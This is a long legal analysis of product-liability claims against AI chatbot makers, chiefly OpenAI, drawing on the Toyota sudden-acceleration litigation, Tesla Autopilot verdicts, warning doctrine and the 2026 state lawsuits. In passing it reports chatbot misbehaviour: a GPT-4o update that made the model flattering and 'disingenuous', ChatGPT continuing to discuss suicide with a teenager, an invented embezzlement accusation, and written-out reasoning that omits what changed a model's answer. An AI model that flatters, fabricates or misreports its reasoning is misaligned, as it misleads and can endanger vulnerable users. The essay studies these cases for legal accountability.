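OpenAI's main legal argument is that ChatGPT is a service, which would defeat the design defect claims without a court examining the design. In the Raine case, it also disputes causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's claims that the chatbot directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used it. The company has also said that he misused ChatGPT and violated its terms.

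The 100 referrals may help OpenAI on causation but hurt it on design. They are evidence that ChatGPT directed him to help, but also that the system could often detect that he was in danger. His parents can ask why it kept discussing suicide with him.

Judges have not yet said much about the merits. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed another suit against OpenAI to continue. The suit concerns a mentally ill man who killed his mother and himself. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that the company argued the case overlapped too much with one in state court. The judge rejected that argument without deciding whether ChatGPT was defective. In San Francisco, whether ChatGPT is a product was still a central question in December, and no judge there is reported to have ruled on its design.

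The argument that a developer's candor lowers expectations is also weaker for the mother's death, because she was a bystander. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court held that bystanders deserve at least as much protection as users because they have no chance to inspect the product or choose a safer one. OpenAI could hardly argue that she had accepted the risks of a chatbot her son was using.

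Opacity has so far played almost no part in these cases. The plaintiffs want to show that OpenAI controlled its design. Matthew Bergman, one of their lawyers, calls the features "deliberate design decisions", according to The San Francisco Focal. An argument that nobody understands ChatGPT would be hard to reconcile with that claim. OpenAI would also gain little from telling a jury that it doesn't know why its chatbot said such things to a teenager.

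This could change when the experts testify, because the alleged defects differ. Memory across conversations is ordinary software that OpenAI's programmers wrote and can switch off, but sycophancy comes at least partly from training and is spread through the weights. OpenAI could argue that it never chose sycophancy and did not know how to remove it without making the model worse.

The plaintiffs would have a good reply from OpenAI's own history. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have encouraged the flattery. Some testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the formal tests and most users' reactions looked good.

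OpenAI dealt with the problem by restoring the previous version, which it could do without understanding the weights. A plaintiff hurt by the withdrawn update could offer the previous version as a reasonable alternative design. Most of the San Francisco plaintiffs can't do this so easily, because they blame GPT-4o in general and the previous version was also GPT-4o. They can still use the episode as evidence that OpenAI could make the model more or less sycophantic by changing its training.

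## Proving a defect that nobody can locate

The families suing OpenAI can name the features they blame, such as ChatGPT's tendency to agree with its users. Other injured people know only that a product malfunctioned. The malfunction doctrine sometimes allows them to win without identifying the defect. In the lawsuits over Toyotas that seemed to speed up by themselves, courts had to decide how far that doctrine extends to software.

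### The malfunction doctrine

Under section 3 of the *Restatement (Third)*, a jury may infer that a defect caused an accident without proof of any specific defect. The plaintiff has to show that accidents of this kind ordinarily result from a product defect, and that this one did not result solely from something else, such as misuse, wear or a bad repair. In one illustration, a driver feels something crack below the steering column of a car with 300 miles on it, and the car swerves into a wall. An expert names four defects that could have caused the crash but cannot say which one did. The jury can still find that the car was defective, and the driver does not have to propose an alternative design.

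The doctrine grew out of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule of negligence law. In *Byrne v. Boadle*, an 1863 English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He had no evidence of what had gone wrong inside, but the court let the jury infer carelessness because barrels rarely fall out of windows unless someone is careless.

Judge Porter (2026) explained in *Coates v. Ford Motor Company* that jurors infer the defendant's carelessness under *res ipsa loquitur*, whereas under the malfunction doctrine they infer that a defect caused the accident and was present when the product left the manufacturer. Boadle controlled his barrel until it fell, but a carmaker gives up control of a car years before most crashes, and owners and mechanics may damage it in the meantime.

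A product's age therefore matters a great deal. Millentine Coates said the airbags in her Ford Explorer went off for no reason and made her crash. The car was 14 years old and had been through three owners and several accidents and repairs. The federal appeals court ruled for Ford. In another August 2026 decision, the Eighth Circuit noted that a bathroom fan blamed for a fire had been in place for more than ten years, long enough for someone to have mishandled it.

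States also differ on the doctrine. In *Ford Motor Company v. Jack Ridgway and Linda Ridgway*, Justice Hecht wrote that Texas law allows circumstantial proof of a defect in certain cases, but that section 3 does not accurately state the Texas rule.

### The Toyota complaints and NASA's study

In 2002 Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the Camry's accelerator pedal and its throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine, with sensors, a motor and software. NASA counted 9,698 complaints of unintended acceleration, across all makes of car, that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, received from 2000 to 2010. Of these, 3,054 were about Toyotas. According to NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011), the vast majority of complaints described a car that was stopped or moving very slowly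 when the throttle opened wide. Drivers often said the brakes had not helped.

Toyota recalled more than seven million vehicles because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Many drivers blamed the electronics instead, and in 2010 NHTSA asked NASA to investigate.

NASA's engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of software and tested six cars that NHTSA had obtained from owners who had complained. They identified two ways the electronics could, in theory, open the throttle wide without leaving an error code. Two precise electrical faults could occur together in the pedal sensors, or the main processor's software could malfunction without the backup monitor detecting it. In one pedal they found a tin whisker, a tiny metal growth, that had caused a partial short circuit. They found no sign that the two electrical faults were occurring together on the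 road, and no path through the software that would cause the problem.

The engineers concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the wide throttle openings drivers had reported. But they added that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of testing can show that a modern car's software has no errors.

NASA's figures support this caution. Drivers reported about one case of unintended acceleration for every 1.4 billion miles, and Toyota had tested its systems over 35 million miles. Even if the electronics had caused every reported case, Toyota would have had about a 1 in 40 chance of seeing the problem during testing (35 million ÷ 1.4 billion).

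NHTSA had better evidence of driver error. In 2010 it inspected crashed cars whose event data recorders had stored what the driver did just before impact. Apart from one case of a trapped pedal, the data indicated that drivers had pressed the accelerator and braked only in the last second or so, if at all. Complaints had also risen with publicity. The agency concluded that most drivers who said their brakes had failed had probably pressed the wrong pedal.

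Toyota announced that its system was designed and tested so that uncommanded acceleration "cannot occur", a much stronger claim than NASA had made.

### Michael Barr's review of the code

Plaintiffs' lawyers then hired Michael Barr, a specialist in the software that runs inside machines. In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr describes leading seven engineers who began reviewing Toyota's source code in January 2012. He eventually wrote an 800-page report.

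The 2005 Camry's software ran 24 small programs, called tasks, at the same time. Barr found that a software bug or a single corrupted bit of memory could stop a task, a failure he called task death, and that the backup monitor would miss most such failures. One large task, known in court as Task X, both calculated how far to open the throttle and checked for faults. If it stopped, the throttle could stay where it was while some of the car's protections stopped working. In one demonstration of task death, a car accelerated past 90 miles per hour and no fail-safe activated for about 30 seconds.

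Barr had shown how the software could fail, but not that it had failed in any particular crash. The Camry's engine computer kept no record of software failures.

He and NASA may not have seen the same evidence. Beasley Allen, a law firm that represented plaintiffs, says that Toyota withheld some source code from NASA and misrepresented how well the Camry's memory was protected, but NASA wrote that its team had unrestricted access to the code.

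### The *Bookout* verdict

Jean Bookout was driving a 2005 Camry in Oklahoma in September 2007 when it sped out of control and crashed. She was seriously hurt, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the accelerator by mistake. A skid mark about 150 feet long, which her lawyers attributed to her pulling the parking brake, made this harder to believe.

On October 24, 2013, the jury found that electronic defects had caused the crash and awarded $3 million in compensation (Los Angeles Times, *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case*, 2013). The jury also found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" for others, which allowed punitive damages. Toyota settled before the jury could set the amount.

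The verdict does not prove that software caused the other crashes. Bookout survived to testify, and her car left physical evidence. Her car was also already moving, so a task death that froze the throttle could plausibly explain the crash, but most complaints involved cars that were stopped or barely moving. The jury could have been right about Bookout's Camry even if NHTSA was right about most other drivers.

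### The *St. John* ruling

Ida St. John's case was harder. In April 2009, when she was 83, she stopped her 2005 Camry at a stop sign in Georgia. She testified on video that when she took her foot off the brake, the car "just went wild" and braking did not slow it. It crossed a schoolyard and hit a brick column at the gymnasium. She died before trial, of causes her estate did not blame directly on the crash.

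Toyota asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, because the plaintiff's experts could not identify the defect. In *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices, & Products*, Judge James Selna (2013) refused to end the case. He predicted that Georgia's supreme court would let a plaintiff prove a software design defect with circumstantial evidence and would not require her to "trace the untraceable". He relied partly on a Georgia case in which a tire blowout had destroyed the part that might have been defective.

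The lack of records helped her. Selna reasoned that if the Camry had logged its software failures, a log showing none would have supported Toyota. Because the car did not record such failures, the missing proof was "merely inconclusive". Toyota had acknowledged that such events were hard to reproduce or test because they left no trace.

But Selna limited what the experts could say. He excluded all testimony about one suspected bug because the experts could have tested it and had not. Barr could explain that task death has unpredictable results, but he could not tell jurors that a software bug had caused this crash. He also could not use his theory about Task X, because a frozen throttle would not explain why a stationary car accelerated.

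Jurors could therefore have reached a conclusion that Selna considered too speculative for an expert to state. He reasoned that they would also have St. John's own testimony. If they believed that she had not touched the accelerator, they would have ruled out the main competing explanation and would have to conclude that the car had malfunctioned. Without a credible witness, the evidence about bugs would have been much weaker.

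### The settlements

Toyota had been settling claims before either decision. It paid $10 million in 2010 over one fatal crash, according to MPR News' *Toyota settles wrongful death lawsuit* (2013). In 2013 it also settled with owners who said the scandal had reduced the value of their cars. Claims Journal (2013) put that settlement at about $1.6 billion, while Capitol Weekly's *Toyota has settled hundreds of sudden acceleration cases* put it at $1.1 billion.

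In December 2013, less than two months after the *Bookout* verdict, the federal court set up a settlement process for the remaining injury and death cases. Capitol Weekly reports that by late 2019 Toyota had settled 537 of them without admitting liability and only six remained. The amounts are confidential. Toyota also agreed in 2014 to pay the Justice Department $1.2 billion, but that case was about hiding the floor mat problem from regulators and customers, not about software.

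Don Slavik, a plaintiffs' lawyer, told reporters that Toyota settled most cases because something seemed to have gone wrong and nobody could explain it. Thomas Livernois, an engineer who has testified for Toyota, replied that companies often settle when they have done nothing wrong. Both explanations are plausible, and because the settlements are confidential, they cannot show which is right.

### How an admission affects the missing proof

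Toyota told the public that its system could not fail in this way, whereas AI developers say openly that they cannot explain their models. If neither side in the medication case can find the cause of the dangerous answer in the model's weights, the chief executive's statement would help the patient explain why her expert cannot point to a fault. Under Selna's reasoning, a judge should not hold that inability against her. The EU's new presumptions could similarly help a European claimant.

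The *Coates* decision is less favorable to her. The computer that controlled Coates's airbags had recorded nothing about the crash, and Coates argued that this was the "functional equivalent of destruction". Porter disagreed because Coates still had the car and the computer, and her own expert had recommended further tests that nobody carried out. The court held that a plaintiff who can inspect the product cannot use the malfunction doctrine. It was predicting Virgin Islands law, and Porter acknowledged that other courts are split.

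An AI developer would say that its model still exists too, so the patient's experts can examine it. The patient could reply that the right to examine billions of numbers does her little good when the company's own chief executive says nobody can interpret them. She would have a much better chance if her expert had first run every practical test. Coates lost partly because her experts had not done this, and St. John's experts were barred from testifying about the suspected bug for the same reason.

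The admission also makes it harder for the company to blame the user by ruling out a defect. After a Toyota crash in California in 2015 that killed five people, investigators found nothing wrong with the car and concluded that the driver must have mistakenly pressed the accelerator for 23 seconds. That reasoning works only if the investigators could have found a fault had there been one. A company that says it cannot trace its model's faults would have trouble arguing that the patient must have confused the assistant.

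The patient is better placed than a car owner in one respect, because a chatbot's weights do not wear out and the company normally keeps them on its own servers. The model's age would therefore give the company little reason to argue that the fault developed later or that someone else caused it, unless another business had added its own instructions or data.

This control would also help her use *res ipsa loquitur* in a negligence claim, but the admission could hurt her there. She would have to show that such answers ordinarily occur only when a company has been careless, and they are poor evidence of carelessness if even the most careful developers cannot prevent them. The malfunction doctrine does not require her to prove carelessness, so the admission does less damage to a claim under section 3.

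### Malfunctions and expected errors

The parties in the Toyota cases mostly argued about whether the cars had accelerated by themselves, because no carmaker expects any of its cars to do that. In the patient's case, a record of the conversation would usually settle what the assistant told her, but the company could still deny that the answer was a malfunction. It would argue that all language models make some mistakes and that this was one of them. A medicine that helps 90 percent of patients has not malfunctioned when it fails to help one of the others.

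Courts have accepted a similar argument about other products. Faegre Drinker's *A Bridge Too Far* (2021), a note from a law firm that defends manufacturers, describes a case in which the plaintiff could not use the malfunction theory because the alleged failure was a known risk of the product. A developer that had published its model's error rate could cite such decisions. A broad statement that the model is unpredictable would help the developer less, because it would not show that the kind of error alleged was a known risk.

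The patient would answer that the company sold the assistant to give safe advice about medicines, and that an instruction to take a dangerous dose is a failure at that one job. This argument is strong for a specialized product but weaker for a general chatbot, because people use a chatbot for many purposes and most of them know it can be wrong.

Even if this argument defeated the malfunction claim, it could help the patient win an ordinary design defect or negligence claim. If the company expected dangerous doses at a known rate, it had notice of the danger, and the patient could ask why it had not installed a dose check.

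### Logs and replay

Unlike NASA, the patient's expert can repeat the event many times. At each step, a language model calculates how likely each possible next word is, and the software usually picks one of the likelier words partly at random. The same question can therefore get a safe answer once and a dangerous answer the next time, so a single safe replay proves very little.

Suppose the company's tests found one dangerous answer for every 10,000 questions about doses. The expert asks the same model the patient's exact question 1,000 times.

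- If 200 answers are dangerous, the patient did not just meet a rare random error. The model handles her question badly, and the low average had hidden this. She has good evidence of a defect even though nobody can locate it in the weights.
- If no answer is dangerous, the result is inconclusive. At a rate of one in 10,000, the expert would see no dangerous answers in 1,000 tries about 90 percent of the time. She would need about 30,000 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing one.
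- If one answer in 30,000 is dangerous, the company can argue more convincingly that this was an expected error. The patient would probably do better to rely on the missing dose check.

The replay has to match the original conversation, so the expert needs the patient's earlier messages, the model version, the system prompt, anything the assistant had remembered or looked up, and the setting that controls how random its choices are. A screenshot from the patient's phone provides almost none of this. With the full record, the expert can also largely avoid the problem of evaluation awareness, because nothing in an identical input distinguishes the replay from the original.

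Even a complete log may not let her reproduce the answer word for word. If the company recorded the random numbers that the software used, she can reuse them. But the computers may round numbers differently depending on how many other users they are serving, and a tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it. She would normally do better to measure how often the dangerous answer appears than to try to recreate it once.

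Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a log may include that text. The text could be powerful evidence if it showed the assistant misreading the patient's dose, but it isn't a reliable account of the cause. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that models often fail to mention information that changed their answer.

Under Selna's reasoning, a company that has no logs could not treat the lack of a recorded fault as proof that none occurred. If it deletes logs after it should have expected a lawsuit, it may face penalties. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a judge to order steps to make up for lost electronic evidence, but the judge can tell jurors to presume that the evidence was unfavorable only if the company meant to keep the other side from using it. In 2025 a federal magistrate judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve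 ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted.

Even with good logs, a plaintiff would have to prove what caused the injury, because the malfunction doctrine helps prove only the defect. Beglinger (2019) describes a man whose surgeons had to finish an operation with ordinary instruments after a da Vinci robot stopped working. He had lasting pain and erectile dysfunction afterward, but he lost his suit against the manufacturer, partly because he had no evidence that the robot's failure had caused his injuries. The medication patient would likewise need evidence that she took the double dose and that it made her ill, such as her pharmacy records, the number of pills left in the bottle and a blood test from the hospital.

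## Warnings, marketing claims and the driver-assistance cases

If the medication patient proves that the assistant's advice made her ill, the company may reply that its chief executive had warned her by writing in an essay that nobody understands such models. The lithium label contains a similar admission, but it also includes instructions for doctors to have blood tests available, while the essay included no instructions for the patient.

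### What makes a warning adequate

A warning can prevent an injury by telling people how to use a product safely or by persuading them not to use it. American courts usually let the jury decide whether a warning was adequate. Jurors consider who received it, when, and how clearly it described the danger and how to avoid it.

A warning normally has to reach someone who can act on it. An essay on a chief executive's website mostly reaches journalists, investors and other people in the industry. Even a patient who read it might not think of it months later, when she has missed a pill and wants to know what to do. The company can show her a warning on her screen at that moment, so a jury may well expect it to.

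The warning also has to convey how serious the danger is. In *Spruill v. Boyle-Midway* (1962), a baby died after drinking furniture polish. The label had a prominent fire warning, but the warning that the polish might be harmful if swallowed was in much smaller print. A federal appeals court upheld a verdict for the family because the jury could find that this wording did not convey to a parent how deadly the polish was.

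A good warning for the medication assistant might be: "This assistant sometimes recommends dangerous doses. Ask a pharmacist before you change yours." Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. That notice appears at the right time, but it is less useful because it doesn't mention doses or whom to call.

A company can also warn people about what it has not tested. Drug labels often say that nobody has established whether the medicine is safe for children. The medication company could tell patients that it had never tested the assistant for people who take more than five medicines. Those patients would then know to be careful, which they would not learn from a general statement that the model is opaque.

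More warnings are not always better, because people stop reading them when they see too many. If the company put the same notice under every answer, including answers about where to store pills, patients would soon ignore it. The company could instead show the notice only when someone asks about changing a dose. The software would have to recognize the topic, but nobody would have to understand how the model chose its answer.

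The company might argue that it had no duty to warn, since sellers generally don't have to warn of dangers that everyone knows about. But people can know that chatbots get dates and names wrong without knowing that a product sold to advise on medicines may recommend a dangerous dose.

The patient must also show that a better warning would have made a difference. New Jersey presumes that a plaintiff would have followed an adequate warning unless the company offers evidence otherwise. California courts generally do not use this presumption. If the patient had ignored a general notice for months, the company would argue that she would have ignored a specific one too. She could reply that she had followed specific instructions before, such as calling her pharmacist whenever a pill bottle told her to.

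### Why a warning rarely excuses a bad design

Even a clear warning may not protect a company that could have made its product safer. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic tried to mount a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch rim. A label on the tire warned never to do this and never to lean over a tire while inflating it, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air. He did both, and the tire exploded. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the finding that the tire was defective because the manufacturer could have used a safer design, as some competitors already did.

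The court followed the *Restatement (Third)*, under which a warning is not a substitute for a reasonable safer design. People forget warnings, misread them or never see them, whereas a safer design protects careless people too.

In the earlier example, the medication assistant caused 40 injuries a year, and a dose-limit check would have prevented 30 of them. If half of patients would follow a good warning, the warning alone would prevent about 20 injuries, and the warning and the check together about 35. Since the warning costs almost nothing, the company should probably do both, and it could not defend leaving out the check by pointing to the warning.

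Warnings matter more when no safer design exists. If the chief executive is right that nobody can remove a certain fault from the model, and no outside safeguard catches it, the company can only warn people, restrict who uses the assistant or stop selling it. His admission would be a reason to warn patients clearly, but it would not count as a warning to them.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Notices that ChatGPT can be wrong helped OpenAI win a defamation case in Georgia in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun rights group. Its summary included a made-up accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI, and the judge ruled for the company without a trial.

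The judge ruled for OpenAI for three independent reasons, as Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover.

The notices mattered most to the first reason, but that reason also rested on other facts. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and he established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false. According to AEI, a think tank, he had also received messages from ChatGPT that it couldn't open the link he had given it. These messages were much more specific than a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes, because they gave a reason why this particular answer was likely to be wrong.

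This part of the ruling is a poor guide to cases about physical injury. Defamation depends on what a reader understood, and Riehl didn't believe what he read. The medication patient took the double dose, so she presumably believed the assistant. The company could still use her experience with chatbots to argue that she was partly to blame.

The judge's reasoning about fault is more helpful to developers. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT when it knew the chatbot would invent facts. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the judge's reply that a publisher is not negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". Otherwise, no amount of care would protect a developer from liability for its model's errors. In a negligence claim, the medication company could make the same argument about its chief executive's statement.

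That argument has two limits. First, Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently and did not challenge OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to prevent errors industry-leading, whereas the patient would have evidence about the missing dose check. Second, the judge objected that Walters's rule would amount to strict liability. That is a good objection in a negligence or defamation case, but it does not answer a claim for a defective product, where strict liability is the law.

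Goldman, a law professor, thinks the case was so weak that it offers only limited lessons. A trial court decided it, so other judges do not have to follow the decision. Tedone adds that disclaimers may count for less as AI becomes more accurate and people rely on it at work. Advertising a chatbot as trustworthy makes that change more likely.

### Tesla's warnings and Elon Musk's promises

Confident marketing can make a warning ineffective. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), a woman died of a blood disease after taking the antibiotic Chloromycetin. Its manufacturer had warned doctors of this danger but also promoted the drug heavily. The California Supreme Court upheld the company's liability because the jury could find that the promotion had led her doctor to disregard the warnings.

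Tesla has faced similar arguments about Autopilot, a set of features that can keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. The driver still has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla told drivers this in the owner's manual and on the car's screen, while Elon Musk, its chief executive, made much bolder claims in public.

One of those claims came up in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Tesla hit a highway barrier in California in 2018 with Autopilot on. Federal investigators found that a game on his phone had probably distracted him. His family's lawyers wanted to question Musk about a recorded 2016 interview in which he said that two Tesla models could already drive autonomously more safely than a person.

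Tesla would neither admit nor deny that the recording was real. Its lawyers argued that Musk, like many famous people, was the subject of deepfakes. In 2023 the judge called this "deeply troubling" because it would let famous people avoid responsibility for anything they said. She tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions about the recording for up to three hours. Tesla settled the case in April 2024, just before the trial, so no jury weighed the interview against the warnings.

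An AI developer would have even more trouble denying that it made its admissions. A plaintiff needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that a statement is genuine. Dario Amodei's essays are on his own website, and Anthropic filed its warnings to investors with a federal regulator.

### The *Banner* appeal

Jeremy Banner died in Florida in 2019 when his Tesla drove under a truck trailer crossing the highway. He had turned on Autopilot about ten seconds earlier and set the speed at 69 miles per hour, 14 over the limit. The car did not brake, and for the last eight seconds it detected no input from him on the wheel or pedals. The trial judge let his family seek punitive damages, partly because Tesla had allegedly misrepresented its technology in advertising and had not adequately warned that Autopilot could miss crossing traffic.

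An appeals court reversed that ruling in February 2025. In *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*, Judge Kuntz (2025) described the warnings. According to the manual, the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system and could not detect every object, especially above 50 miles per hour. Before first using the steering feature, Banner had to accept a message that it was for highways with "no cross-traffic". Each time a driver turned the feature on, the screen was programmed to show a reminder to keep both hands on the wheel.

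These warnings were much better than a chief executive's essay because they reached the driver when he needed them and described almost exactly the danger that killed him.

Florida allows punitive damages for negligence only when the conduct is as bad as criminal manslaughter. Kuntz found no evidence that Tesla knew, or should have known, that its features were likely to cause death or great bodily injury. He relied partly on the repeated warnings and on evidence that Autopilot was state of the art and met industry standards. The family could still sue for ordinary damages, so the court did not decide whether the warnings made up for any flaw in the design. An AI developer could cite the case to show that specific warnings are evidence against recklessness, even if they don't excuse a bad design.

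### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A jury in Miami reached a very different result about five months later, in August 2025. In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

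Judge Beth Bloom let the jury consider claims for defective design and failure to warn. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and that Tesla's marketing had encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs' lawyers said even the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people. Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who admitted he had been wrong to take his attention off the road. It also argued that he had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator.

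The jury assigned 33 percent of the fault to Tesla, and McGee was mainly responsible for the rest. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million.

The split of fault suggests that when a user ignores a warning, a jury can reduce the company's liability without eliminating it. McGee's carelessness reduced the compensation Tesla owed by two-thirds. The warnings were of no use to Benavides Leon and Angulo, who never had a chance to read them. Similarly, a chatbot developer's warnings to users would be of no use to a stranger whom a user hurts with the chatbot's help.

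Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. She found that the evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending.

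The two sides also disagree about how to apply a pretrial agreement that limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Tesla bases the limit on only its own share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce its total bill to about $172 million. The plaintiffs base it on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which would leave the award unchanged.

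*Banner* could help Tesla on appeal. Federal judges must apply Florida law in this case, and they usually follow a state appeals court unless they think the state's supreme court would disagree. The plaintiffs can reply that *Banner* concerned different evidence and a driver who had accepted the warnings himself. They also have a jury's verdict, whereas the family in *Banner* was only asking permission to seek punitive damages. But the Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that a jury that mostly blamed the driver had no legal basis for punishing Tesla so heavily.

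Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the appeals court in July 2026 to throw out the judgment against Tesla or at least cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Five weeks earlier, he had sued OpenAI and reserved the right to seek punitive damages from it. If the court rules broadly for Tesla, OpenAI will probably cite the decision against him.

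### When there is no driver to warn

A robotaxi carries passengers without a human driver, so nobody in the car can act on a warning to watch the road. Passengers can decide not to ride but can do little about a truck crossing the road ahead, and pedestrians can't choose whether to be exposed to the risk.

Warnings would therefore do very little for the company in a case like *Benavides* if the car were a robotaxi. Had a robotaxi hit the SUV, there would have been no driver like McGee to take most of the blame. The company might have owed the full $129 million in compensation, unless another driver or one of the victims was partly at fault. The main question would be whether the company should have designed the car differently, tested it more or kept it off that road.

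Chatbots are more like Autopilot, because the user can check an answer before acting on it. AI agents are closer to robotaxis. Suppose the medication company lets its assistant order refills and program the patient's automatic pill dispenser. A notice that the assistant can make mistakes won't help the patient if she never sees the dose before the dispenser releases it. The company could make the warning more useful by requiring her to approve each change, but a patient who has approved 200 correct doses may not look carefully at the next one.

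Tesla put its cautions on the driver's screen, while its chief executive made confident claims in public. Several AI developers have instead put their most candid statements in essays, technical reports and filings, and their most reassuring ones in advertisements. Users see a brief notice that the product can make mistakes, but few will read the detailed statements. Several states now claim that OpenAI broke the law by reassuring customers about dangers it knew of.

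### The states' suits against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten claims, including negligence, defective design, failure to warn and fraudulent misrepresentation, and also names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Four of the claims are under Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. That law covers both goods and services, so OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would not defeat those four claims.

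Florida quotes OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a team of "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It also cites advertisements that encouraged people to use ChatGPT to manage their health. The state says these advertisements did not mention that ChatGPT can be wrong.

To show that OpenAI knew better, the state relies partly on the company's own admissions:

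- In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that the model might give advice on committing crimes when it received unsafe input.
- In April 2025, OpenAI admitted that an update to GPT-4o had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous".
- In 2015, Altman said that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

The 2023 report is the best evidence of the three for the claims about violence, because it describes a particular kind of dangerous answer. The 2025 admission is similarly useful for the claims about flattery and delusions. Altman's remark came seven years before ChatGPT was released and has nothing to do with teenagers or self-harm. None of the three is about opacity, but Florida's case depends on what OpenAI knew its chatbot might tell people, not on whether the company understood why the chatbot would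 say it.

Florida also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into a week to launch the model a day before Google's. If the state proves this, the compressed schedule will be much stronger evidence against OpenAI's assurances about testing than any general remark about the risks of AI.

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The suits share lawyers and much of their wording. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main accusation is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. The states include some unusual items among those claims, such as OpenAI's origins as a nonprofit, its unfulfilled promise to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and the age rating it gave its app. They also cite its admissions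 about the Hugging Face attack, which is the subject of California's suit.

The eight states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some also want limits on AI models that improve themselves, unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. A developer that says it cannot fully measure alignment would find that condition very hard to meet.

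Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on October 23, and its lawyers put Altman's 2015 remark at the top of the petition. Smalley (2026) reports in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation and a court-appointed expert to approve new models. Some of the wording is nearly identical to Florida's, and the two states share an outside lawyer, so the Texas suit adds less independent support than it might seem to. Klibanoff (2026) notes in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Paxton, the Texas attorney general, was running for the US Senate with heavy financial support from Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI. That may help explain why he sued, but it doesn't show whether the allegations are true.

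### How candor and reassurance can conflict

OpenAI could argue that it cannot have hidden dangers it published, but a truthful statement in one place does not necessarily correct a misleading one elsewhere. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), companies mailed people small checks that looked like refunds or rebates. Depositing a check signed the recipient up for a paid internet service, as the fine print disclosed. A federal appeals court still found the mailing deceptive because of the overall impression it gave. The case arose under federal consumer law, but Florida's statute requires its courts to give great weight to how federal law treats deception.

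A parent who sees an advertisement about teen safety is unlikely to find a warning in a technical report. The report may therefore hurt OpenAI by showing that the company knew of a danger and could have described it to parents in plain words.

OpenAI has some good answers to the states' claim that its advertising was false. Courts generally don't treat vague boasts as promises, so OpenAI could dismiss "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" as ordinary sales talk. A product can "help" keep teenagers safe without being safe in every conversation. A 2023 admission about GPT-4 does not prove that an advertisement for a later model with more safeguards was false, so the states would need evidence about the version OpenAI was advertising.

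OpenAI has mostly defended its safeguards in public. In *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company calls its protections for young users "industry-leading" and lists parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate models. It also says that "no system can be perfect" and that new AI policies should apply to the whole industry. After the Texas suit, it told reporters that it works closely with experts to reduce risks.

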